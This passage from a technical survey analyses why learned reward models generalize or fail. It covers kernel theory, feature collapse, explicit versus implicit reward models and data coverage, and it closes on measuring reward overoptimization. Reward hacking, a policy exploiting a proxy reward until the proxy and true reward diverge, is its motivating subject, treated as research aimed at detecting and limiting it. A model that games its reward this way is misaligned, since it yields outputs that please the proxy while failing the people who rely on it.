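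Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization. The cubic term supports their first claim when all the evidence comes from the reference policy. A developer could still find the turning point during training by collecting judgments on the policy's current responses. For a tilted policy, the derivative of average true reward with respect to 1/β equals the covariance of true and proxy reward under that policy. In the quadratic example, this covariance is 1 at the start, 0.15 at a shift of 3 and zero at the peak. Measuring it requires no assumption about the shape of the true reward further out, but the developer has to train the policy and pay for new labels along the way.

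## Measurements: whether trained networks follow the kernel predictions

The learning-curve formula assumes Gaussian-like eigenfunctions and a fixed embedding, but real reward models usually have neither. Researchers have measured how much these violations matter, mostly on image classifiers. The evidence from language models is newer and comes mostly from text classification, with very little from preference data.

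### Predicting test error from the training set alone

To use the formula directly, a developer has to know the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole data distribution. Sample eigenvalues are a poor substitute when the features have many more dimensions than there are examples. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed empirical NTKs of image classifiers and found that the eigenvalues kept changing as they added images, so one sample didn't show how fast the true eigenvalues fall. Generalized cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, avoids this problem because it needs only the training error and the similarity table of the training examples.

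GCV is a variant of leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one example, refits the model and tests it on the missing example. Ridge regression doesn't require the refitting. Let S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹ be the matrix that turns the training labels into the model's predictions. The error on example i after leaving it out equals its ordinary training error divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ. GCV replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average over all examples:

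GCV = mean squared training error / (1 − tr(S)/n)²

The trace of S is the total learnability from the conservation law. If 1,000 examples produce a total learnability of 800 and a training error of 0.01, GCV predicts an error of 0.01/(1 − 800/1,000)² = 0.25 on new data. The average theory contains the same correction in the form (nλ/κ)², so GCV in effect estimates the unknown κ from the training set. Wei and colleagues prove that GCV's estimate converges to the true error under a condition from random matrix theory that includes Gaussian features as a special case. The condition is roughly that the sample's similarities behave like those of the whole population with a larger ridge penalty.

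The researchers tested GCV on five combinations of network and dataset, with ResNets of 18 to 101 layers and datasets such as CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Food-101. Four of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Over a wide range of training set sizes and penalties, the correlation between predicted and actual test error was 0.979 to 0.999. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the actual test error in both absolute and relative terms. A formula based only on eigenvalues did worse, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.98, even though the researchers fitted its two free parameters to the actual test errors.

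A third predictor, based on the length of the fitted weight vector, correlated negatively with test error in all five cases. As the training set grew, the length increased faster than the theory allows, while the error fell. Guarantees like the one by Zhu and colleagues for comparison data assume a limit B on the length of the true weight vector. If preference data behave like these images, any valid B is too large for such guarantees to be useful.

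GCV is less accurate when the penalty is very small, because the training error and the correction factor both approach zero. It also assumes squared error and independent examples from the test distribution. Examples in preference datasets are often not independent. A labeler who ranks nine responses to one prompt produces 36 comparisons, and GCV would treat them as independent and probably underestimate the error on new prompts. Wei and colleagues leave logistic regression and distribution shift for future work.

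### What pretraining does to the kernel

The same study explains why pretrained features generalize better than random ones. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−1−γ) and the target's squared weight on the i-th eigenvector falls like i^(−δ). The target's power in the i-th eigenfunction is the product of the two. With the best penalty, theory predicts that the error falls like n^(−α), where α = γ + δ.

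| Features | Eigenvalue rate γ | Weight rate δ | Predicted α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, random | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The kernel's eigenvalues fall more slowly with pretrained features than with random ones. The pretrained features therefore have more active directions, which on its own would make learning slower. Pretraining still helps because it moves the target's power toward the eigenfunctions that the kernel learns first. On CIFAR-100, cutting the error by 10% takes about 2.3 times as many images with pretrained features and roughly 1,900 times as many with random ones. A developer who compares two language models by their eigenvalues alone,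 without labels, could therefore easily choose the worse one.

The developer's choice of kernel also matters. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the whole network gave a test error of 15.9%, regression on the empirical NTK gave 19.0%, and regression on the last layer's activations gave 33.9%. The order was the same on the other three datasets in this comparison. The last-layer kernel takes less compute, and it is exact for a reward model with a frozen embedding. If the lower layers also train, it could badly overestimate the number of comparisons needed.

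### Learning curves from the covariance of the data

GCV gives the error at the current training set size. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) predicts the whole learning curve without computing a similarity table. Its method applies to kernels that don't change when all inputs rotate together, such as the Gaussian kernel and the NTKs of wide fully connected networks.

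They find the principal directions of the data and rescale the position z along each one to have variance 1. They then guess that the kernel's eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates, which begin 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of each product is a constant that depends on its total degree, multiplied by the original variance of each direction raised to the degree of the polynomial in that direction. The guess comes from expanding a wide kernel in powers of the input. Each power contributes much less than the one before, so the eigenfunctions appear in order of degree. Each eigenfunction must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

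For example, if the data has variance 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 has eigenvalues proportional to 0.1 for a linear trend in the first direction, 0.01 for a quadratic pattern in the first direction, and 0.001 for a linear trend in the second. The kernel therefore needs about a tenth as many examples to learn the quadratic pattern as to learn the linear trend in the second direction. This quadratic pattern is the same function as the missing term in the earlier overoptimization example. A linear head can't learn it from any amount of data, but a head with a Gaussian kernel could.

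Karkada and colleagues measured each target's coefficients on these polynomials and put them into the standard learning-curve formula. The predictions closely matched kernel regression on three image datasets (CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet), both for artificial polynomial targets and for real labels merged into two classes. They also found out where the method breaks:

- The kernel is too narrow, so that higher powers are no longer small.
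- The data have few effective dimensions, so that the lengths of inputs vary a lot. This affects the Laplace kernel and the NTKs of ReLU networks, but not the Gaussian kernel.
- The data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement worsened as they moved from natural photographs to handwritten digits and then to tables of measurements.

Language-model embeddings that form tight clusters by topic or format might fail the third condition, and it would be easy to check.

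They also trained ordinary three-layer networks in a setting where the features change a great deal. The networks learned the polynomials in the order the kernel predicts, but the training time grew like one over the square root of the eigenvalue. With a fixed kernel, it would grow like one over the eigenvalue. A polynomial with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue therefore took about ten times as long to learn, rather than a hundred times as long.

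### Does a language model keep its kernel during fine-tuning?

Malladi and colleagues ran an early test on RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, using 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Regression on the empirical NTK reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. On eight of those, fine-tuning also met the two conditions for kernel behavior. The hand-picked thresholds for these conditions were generous. The linearized model had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by a relative distance of up to 2, so a kernel whose entries all doubled would pass.

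Malladi and colleagues turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. Kernel behavior was consistently absent on five tasks, most of which had awkwardly worded prompts. When the task was to sort questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and with 16 examples per class fine-tuning reached 80% accuracy while the kernel reached 56%. Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the new task resemble pretraining, so the model already nearly solves it and its weights hardly need to move.

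This makes the result harder to apply to reward models, which usually get a new head that outputs a score. Their theorem requires the initial error to vanish as the network gets wider, which they note is impossible with a randomly initialized head. In their experiments without prompts, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3, even though they fitted the new head before training the other layers.

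In more recent work with larger models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on financial sentiment with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. The size of the NTK changed during training, but its direction hardly did. The cosine between the current and initial kernels, flattened into vectors, stayed above 0.99. They also used the initial kernel to pick 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialized field such as medicine or law. Training on this mix raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while training on the specialized examples alone raised them by 0.8 and 0.9.

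A cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds. At that value, the bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the deviation from fixed-kernel training is still about 14% of the size of the main term. The cosine is also insensitive to small eigenvalues. In the earlier example with 111 eigenfunctions, deleting the entire tail of a hundred would make half of target X impossible to learn, but the cosine with the original kernel would still be 0.995. If a subtle preference lies in the tail, the way the kernel treats it can therefore change even when the cosine is stable.

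Developers can also keep a network closer to linear by penalizing its distance from the pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) tests this penalty and proves a bound on the gap between the network and its linear approximation. With RoBERTa-base on movie-review sentiment, a penalty strength of 50 reduced the gap from 2.79 to 1.71, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. A strength of 10 reduced the gap to 2.30 and accuracy to 91.2%. Weak penalties widened the gap, to 3.40 at a strength of 0.1.

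They also propose predicting performance before training from the NTK's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. Across four datasets, lower condition numbers mostly went with higher accuracy, but four datasets of different difficulty are weak evidence. Within one dataset, the condition number predicts very little. On IMDb film reviews, changing which layers to train moved it from 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The researchers attribute such mismatches to the added constant, which they didn't adjust for the number of trained parameters. A simpler explanation is that the condition number, like the eigenvalue formula that did poorly on images, doesn't depend on the labels.

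Only one of these studies, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026), uses preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and uses a response's change in log-probability as its implicit reward. The paper gives each pair a feature vector, which is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability. This is the difference vector with gradients in place of embeddings. If training is linear and some change of weights ranks every pair correctly, long training moves the weights in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin. Only the few pairs at that margin determine this direction.

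Sasaki and Sato tracked how much each of 1,000 pairs contributed to the update. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs had 12% of the total weight after one epoch and 52% after three. This fits the linear theory but doesn't confirm it, because any model trained with a logistic loss gives less weight to pairs it already ranks confidently. Sasaki and Sato also warn that linearization may not hold throughout DPO training of large models.

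The number after the first epoch is more useful for reward models, since developers usually train them for a single pass over the data. If the weights are equally even for reward models, the total update is close to an unweighted sum of the pairs' feature vectors. The numerator of preference alignment measures that sum, so alignment may describe short training runs better than the theory of long training suggests.

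### How training rotates the kernel toward the labels

A small model shows how training changes a network's own kernel. Let a trainable matrix W produce the embedding h = Wz from a fixed input vector z, and let the reward be u·Wz. For a comparison whose inputs differ by d, a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes W by

ΔW = η σ(−u·Wd) u dᵀ

The embedding of any input z therefore moves along the head's direction u, by an amount proportional to d·z. In the first section's example, the coordinates are correctness and length, and a comparison with d = (1, 2) left the head at u = (0.5, 1). If W is the identity at that point and the learning rate is 1, a second step on the same pair stretches embeddings by 19% in the direction (1, 2) and doesn't change them in the perpendicular direction, so similarities along (1, 2) grow by about 42%. The kernel now gives more weight to the mixture of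 correctness and length that this pair happened to reward. Feature learning makes the model quicker to learn whatever separates its training pairs, including length if the pairs don't distinguish it from quality.

Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect layer by layer. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, batch sizes and data treatments, and kept the 36 that reached at least 95% training accuracy. Their test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. Centered alignment with the labels increased from early to late layers on both training and test images. In the best network, the last hidden layer's kernel began with 256 active directions and ended with about 10, the number of classes. The NTK of a smaller network also became more aligned with the labels as the network learned to classify handwritten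 digits.

High alignment on the training images did not guarantee good generalization. One network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers but only 75.2% test accuracy. Across the 36 networks, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with the last layer's alignment on training images, 0.85 with its alignment on test images, and 0.92 with the average alignment of all layers on test images. Momentum, an optimizer setting, had a correlation of 0.94 with training alignment but only 0.45 with test accuracy. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, had a correlation of only 0.16 with training alignment but 0.81 with test accuracy. Choosing a training recipe by its training alignment would therefore have favored momentum over augmentation.

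Fitting the labels pulls together the embeddings of examples with the same label, even when the labels are meaningless. A large enough reward model trained to fit coin-flip preferences would also produce difference vectors that share a direction on its training pairs. As with kernels tuned for alignment, a fair measurement requires held-out pairs or the embedding from before training.

The kernel at the end of training can still describe the finished network well, even if nobody could have known that kernel at the start. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) used the NTK of trained networks for ridge regression on the same data. In simulations, this "after-kernel" had lower test error than the network in every setting. Training the weights to minimize an estimate of the kernel's test error worked even better. For ridge regression, this estimate is algebraically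 the same as GCV. The reported experiments on digits and particle-physics data used small networks, with hidden layers of 32 to 128 units, and only 1,000 training examples.

Larger models may depend more on feature learning. *Spectral Reach* (2026) tracks which NTK eigenvalues contribute most to the current reduction in loss. Learning starts with the large eigenvalues and moves into the tail of small ones, and larger models get further into the tail. Models with frozen representations stall earlier because they lack feature learning, which strengthens the gradients for weak patterns. A learning curve computed from a language model's initial embedding may therefore underestimate how well the model learns subtle preferences when the whole network is trained.

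Feature learning is less of an obstacle to searching for reward hacking than to estimating sample complexity, because a developer can compute the reward model's final embeddings after training it and before training any policy. The score is exactly linear in those embeddings. But the preference labels have already shaped them, so a Gaussian process that treats them as fixed in advance will tend to be overconfident.

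### Feature collapse

The most serious form of this overconfidence is feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same embeddings as familiar ones. The training loss does little to preserve differences between inputs that don't help predict the labels. A reward model has a single output, so in the extreme case all its embeddings would lie along one line. A strange response with a score in the normal range would then have nearly the same embedding as ordinary responses, so its posterior variance would be low.

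Normalization can have a similar effect even if training doesn't directly change the component along the unfamiliar direction. Suppose an embedding has a component of 1 along a direction that the comparisons cover and 1 along a direction that they don't, and the model rescales every embedding to a length of √2. If training stretches the first component tenfold, rescaling shrinks the second to 0.14. With a standard normal prior on the head's weights, the second component's contribution to the standard deviation of the score also falls from 1 to 0.14, without any new data about that direction.

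In 2021, Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues studied this failure in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They put a Gaussian process on top of a trained image network and showed that its uncertainty could stay low far from the training data if nothing prevented the network from collapsing distances. Their remedy combines residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, with a limit on how much a layer can change distances. If the added part changes any distance by at most a fraction c, the whole layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so different inputs can't end up with the same embedding. The guarantee weakens with depth because these factors multiply, so twelve layers with c = 0.5 could still shrink a distance by a factor of 4,096.

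Jeremiah Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2020 and also tested it on text, with the language model BERT. The model had to sort users' requests into known categories and flag those that belonged to none, and the method flagged these better than an ordinary classifier did. Janis Postels and colleagues later compared several such methods on images. They found that the methods detected clearly unfamiliar inputs well but gave poorly calibrated uncertainty under distribution shift. The poor calibration is more worrying for reward models, because a policy in training moves away from familiar responses gradually.

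Preserving distances is also harder to justify for text than for images. Two paraphrases can share few words, while adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. A reward model should give paraphrases similar embeddings and separate a sentence from its negation. A rule that only preserves distances between the input words would keep some paraphrases too far apart and some negated sentences too close to the originals.

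## Controlled tests: where reward models transfer and where they fail

The measurements on image and text classifiers can't show whether the kernel determines which preferences a reward model carries over to new responses. Razin and colleagues tested this more directly by training two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss, that differed only in how they compute the score.

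### Two rewards from one language model

An explicit reward model is the kind described so far, with a linear head on the embedding of the whole response. An implicit reward model has no head. Its reward measures how much more likely the language model has become to write the response:

r(x,y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is a copy of it from before training, and β is a constant. Direct preference optimization uses this reward. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models rank unseen responses less accurately than explicit ones.

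Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out what one training step does to an unseen response, with embeddings held fixed. For an explicit model, this is the update from the first section. With g = σ(−u·d), the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, a step of size η changes the score of an unseen response y′ to a prompt x′ by

ηg h(x′,y′)·d

An implicit model has an embedding for every position in a response, and a matrix with one row per vocabulary token turns each embedding into next-token probabilities. Write h_k for the embedding at position k, p_k for the predicted probabilities there, and e_k for a vector that is 1 at the token that actually follows and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the matrix is (e_k − p_k)h_kᵀ. The inner product of two such gradients splits into an embedding similarity, h_k·h_l, and a coefficient:

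ρ = (e_k − p_k)·(e_l − p_l)

To first order in η, the unseen response's reward changes by ηgβ² times the difference between two sums. One sum is of ρ h_k·h_l over every pairing of a position in the unseen response with a position in the chosen response, and the other is the same sum with the rejected response in place of the chosen one. ρ is positive when the tokens at the two positions are the same, but it can be negative when they differ, and it tends to be most negative when each token was a likely choice in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

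In a simple example, an implicit reward model gives one-word answers to a single prompt, with probabilities of 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "sure", 0.2 for "no" and 0.1 for "never". A training step that prefers "yes" to "no" changes their rewards by +0.8 and −1.2, in units of ηgβ²‖h‖², and changes the rewards of "sure" and "never" by −0.2 each. No amount of training on this pair will separate "sure" from "never". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit model trained on one-token responses has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of unseen tokens. An explicit model can do better if "sure" has an embedding like that of "yes". Its head converges to the direction that separates the training pairs with the largest margin, so the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

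### The paraphrase test

The theorem assumes fixed embeddings, but the experiments train every parameter. Razin and colleagues used prompts in which a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts. All the reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate, while the implicit models were 2.2% accurate on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones.

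Under the theory for unseen tokens, we would expect about 50%, and the shortfall probably comes from the wording. Two of the four rejected responses began with "My judgement", and both paraphrases of the chosen responses began with "My response". The first token's embedding depends only on the prompt, so making "My" less likely in the rejected responses also penalized the correct paraphrases. This fits the token-level explanation, but most paraphrases wouldn't happen to share their first word with rejected responses.

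Razin and colleagues report the most useful result for forecasting in a footnote. They computed the maximum-margin direction from the embeddings before any reward training, and it ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models. The initial embeddings therefore predicted the transfer, though the task was very easy.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model recognized them in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it never generated a correct cycle. This suggests that a model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. A theorem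 also supports this, showing that a model can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while its probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). The experiment is better evidence because this bound is loose. At the β of 0.01 used in the experiments, a margin of 0.1 allows the probability to grow by a factor of up to 22,000.

### Chat, mathematics and code

In a more realistic comparison, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models and three random seeds. RewardBench is a standard benchmark for reward models.

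| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, unseen pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Math | RewardMATH, unseen pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
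| Math | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Math | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

As the embedding kernel predicts, the explicit models handled new wording better. They still did better when the head used the average embedding of all tokens and when the implicit reward left out π_ref, so neither difference explains the gap. But the explicit models lost 6.5 points when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept their meaning, so the loss is mostly because the trained embeddings still depend on wording.

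The kernel argument doesn't predict the results on new domains. Under the update formula, training on chat comparisons changes the reward of a mathematical solution through the inner products of its embedding with the chat difference vectors. Razin and colleagues didn't measure those inner products, so they had no prediction for the 51.3% accuracy on RewardBench math. The implicit models reached 73.7% on the same test after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on math, the opposite of what one would expect if they were learning mathematics from the comparisons. The paper doesn't establish what causes these differences.

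Differences of a few points should be read with caution because each test set has only 200 pairs, which gives a single accuracy a standard error of about three points. The paper's error bars cover only variation between random seeds, not this sampling error. The gaps on paraphrases and RewardBench math are far too large for sampling error to matter, but it could matter for the gap on French translations.

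The size of the reward gap also did not show where the models failed. Relative to the spread of scores on each test set, the explicit chat models' average gap was 1.09 on RewardBench math, where their accuracy was near chance, and 1.01 on unseen chat pairs.

### Connectivity and margin on frozen embeddings

To forecast failures like the one on math, a developer needs to know how well one set of comparisons covers another. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity. For a linear head, it is the smallest value, over all weight vectors w, of

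average of (w·d)² over training pairs / average of (w·d)² over test pairs

In a hypothetical example, training pairs differ a lot in length (mean square 4) and little in correctness (mean square 0.25), while test pairs differ equally in both (mean square 1). If length and correctness are uncorrelated, connectivity is 0.25. Correctness sets this value because the training pairs cover that direction worst.

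If the eigenfunctions come from difference vectors, connectivity equals 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix from the theory of distribution shift. The overlap formula weights each direction by how much of the reward the head has failed to learn there. Connectivity does not use the reward and depends only on the worst direction, so a developer can compute it without labels, but a direction irrelevant to the reward can determine its value.

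The other measure is the margin, the absolute difference between the true rewards of two responses. Connectivity c guarantees that the mean squared error of the predicted gaps on test pairs is at most E/c, where E is the same error on the training distribution. Since only an error at least as large as the margin can reverse a ranking, Markov's inequality gives, for any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − E/(k²c)

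Pukdee and colleagues first varied both quantities in a synthetic problem with 16 items and a known reward. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons and on pairs with the smallest margins. Varying which responses appeared as rejected moved connectivity between about 4 and 0.006. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

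They then trained linear heads on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. They evaluated all the heads on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which another reward model had relabeled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
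| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

They interpret the results to mean that a head needs both a large margin and good connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, have large margins but cover the general-purpose test pairs poorly. SHP has the best connectivity but the smallest margin, and UltraFeedback does well on both.

This is a sensible interpretation, but four datasets are too few to test a theory with two variables. HH-RLHF has higher values than PKU-SafeRLHF on both measures without being more accurate, although the difference in accuracy is within the noise. The measures themselves are also less clean than in the theory:

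- Connectivity should be 1 when the training and test distributions match. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set was 0.0009. With thousands of embedding coordinates, some direction that the finite samples barely cover probably determines the estimate.
- The theorem is about the margin of the true reward, but the table gives the margin of the learned one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 11 means 99.998% confidence, yet these heads got 18% to 26% of the test pairs wrong. So the learned margin may say more about how hard the head fitted its data than about how different the responses are.
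- The reward model that relabeled the test pairs is itself built on Llama-3.1-8B, so its judgments may be easier than human ones for a head on Llama embeddings to match.

Even so, this is the closest existing experiment to the theory's setting, because the embeddings really are fixed and only the training pairs change.

### Distances between embeddings

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, tested whether responses that are close in embedding space get similar rewards. For each reward model, they correlated the distance between two responses' embeddings with the absolute difference between their scores. The correlation was 0.87 and 0.86 for two recent Skywork reward models and 0.71 for the older Eurus-RM-7B.

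Some correlation is automatic, because the score difference is the length of the embedding difference times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. If embedding differences of every length were equally likely to point in any direction, the linear correlation would depend on how much the lengths vary. It would be about 0.25 if the standard deviation of the lengths were a fifth of their mean, and it could not exceed 0.80. Values of 0.86 and 0.87 therefore suggest that embedding differences, or at least the longer ones, lie largely along the direction of the weight vector. Such alignment may be a sign of the feature collapse discussed in the last section, since a fully collapsed embedding would give a correlation of 1. A high correlation does not show that the score is right, because the comparison is with the model's own score.

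Li and colleagues' training experiment is more informative. The policy produced eight responses to each prompt, and they smoothed the rewards so that responses with similar reward-model embeddings got similar values. For just two responses with similarity K, a smoothing strength of 1 would divide the reward gap by 1 + 2K. Smoothing raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.5% to 57.8%, as judged by GPT-4.1. When they repeated the training with other sources of similarity, score differences had little effect, the policy's own embeddings gave part of the gain, and randomly reassigned reward-model embeddings gave worse results than no smoothing. The reward model's embeddings therefore contain useful information about preferences that the head's single score leaves out.

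Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, looked at the policy's embeddings instead. On average, responses with the same preference label were more similar than responses with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This gap is close to the quantity summed in the numerator of kernel-target alignment, but they didn't compute an alignment from it or use it to predict a reward model's accuracy.

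In 2024, Rui Yang and colleagues proposed regularizing a reward model's hidden states by keeping the original language-modeling head and training it on a text-generation loss alongside the preference loss. The added loss encourages the network to preserve useful differences between responses that may already exist in the embedding before reward training, and that the preference labels alone would let it discard. Yang and colleagues reported better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. This is consistent with regularization limiting feature collapse, but the improvement could have other causes. Measuring the kernel's eigenvalues with and without the extra loss would be a more direct check.

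### Process reward models and formatting

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished response. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that such a model still performed well under a modest distribution shift. On 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked better solutions from 100 candidates per question than a model that scored only whole solutions, and it also beat majority voting.

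Transfer to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, has been harder. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven language models on three mathematics benchmarks. At each step, the language model wrote five continuations and the process reward model chose one. This guidance raised the accuracy of ordinary mathematics models by as much as 70% in relative terms. It did not help the three reasoning models, whose accuracy fell by up to 14%.

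To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict the final score from each layer's activations. For ordinary solutions, activations in the early layers barely predicted the score, and accuracy peaked only in the second half of the network. For reasoning outputs, activations in the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variance in the scores. Layers this early have processed little meaning, so these scores probably depend on surface features.

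They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Of 32,768 features in a middle layer, they identified 50 that were reliably more active on reasoning outputs. Forty of these responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and special characters, and only ten to mathematical content.

The formatting result is weaker than the 80% figure suggests. The researchers selected features that distinguish reasoning outputs from ordinary ones, not features that change the score. Reasoning outputs have unusual formatting, so formatting features would be expected to turn up. To show that these features mislead the reward model, the researchers would need to remove them and show that the score changes. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) comes closer to this in other process reward experiments, where correcting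 for confounding features improved final accuracy on mathematics without retraining the reward model. The failure on reasoning models may also have another cause. These models often try an idea, notice a mistake and go back, and choosing the best-looking step each time may interfere with that.

Reasoning outputs may vary strongly in directions that the training data hardly covered. Those directions would then have large entries in the overlap matrix. Dontsov and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have the model's training data.

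### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have computed kernel-target alignment, or an eigenfunction decomposition, on reward-model embeddings and compared it with accuracy on held-out or shifted preferences. Several studies make related measurements. Pukdee and colleagues compute covariances of difference vectors but don't examine how the preference is spread over the eigenvectors of those covariances. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trains probes on reward-model embeddings for six kinds of preference, and finds that the results correlate strongly with how well language models align when trained with those reward models. A probe's accuracy shows whether information is present in the embedding, but a kernel theory should also predict how many comparisons are needed to learn that information.

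The experiment would be cheap, because everything needed is already in the studies above:

1. Take frozen embeddings from a dozen or more language models, along with one preference dataset. Set aside some pairs for testing, keeping all comparisons that share a prompt on the same side of the split.
2. From the remaining difference vectors, compute alignment, the eigenvalues and the preference's coefficients on the eigenvectors. Use them to predict the error at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons.
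3. Train heads at those sizes, with both squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss, and compare. If only the squared-error heads follow the prediction, the logistic loss is to blame, not the kernel.
4. For paraphrases, translations, math and code, compute the overlap matrix from unlabeled pairs and write down the predicted ranking of errors before looking at any labels.

Model size could explain a correlation across language models, so a cleaner test would use one model and stretch its embeddings along chosen directions. An invertible stretch changes only the kernel. It removes no information, and with unlimited data an unpenalized linear head could undo it completely. Tripling the length coordinate in the earlier four-response example was a stretch of this kind. If heads trained on few comparisons get worse by the predicted amount after such a stretch, and recover as the data grow, the kernel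 is causing the difference.

The forecast should also have to beat a simple alternative, which is to train a head on 100 comparisons and check its accuracy on another 100. If that accuracy ranks embeddings just as well, a developer has little reason to compute alignment on familiar data. The overlap matrix would still be worth computing for new domains, where the developer has responses but no labels.

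## Optimization experiments: whether embedding-based uncertainty tracks reward hacking

The controlled tests scored reward models on fixed sets of responses. In practice, optimization pushes the policy toward the responses that score highest. An uncertainty estimate is therefore useful only if it rises on responses where the proxy and gold rewards diverge, and if penalizing it produces a better policy than optimizing less.

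### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout dozens of training runs, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's proxy and gold rewards.

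If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

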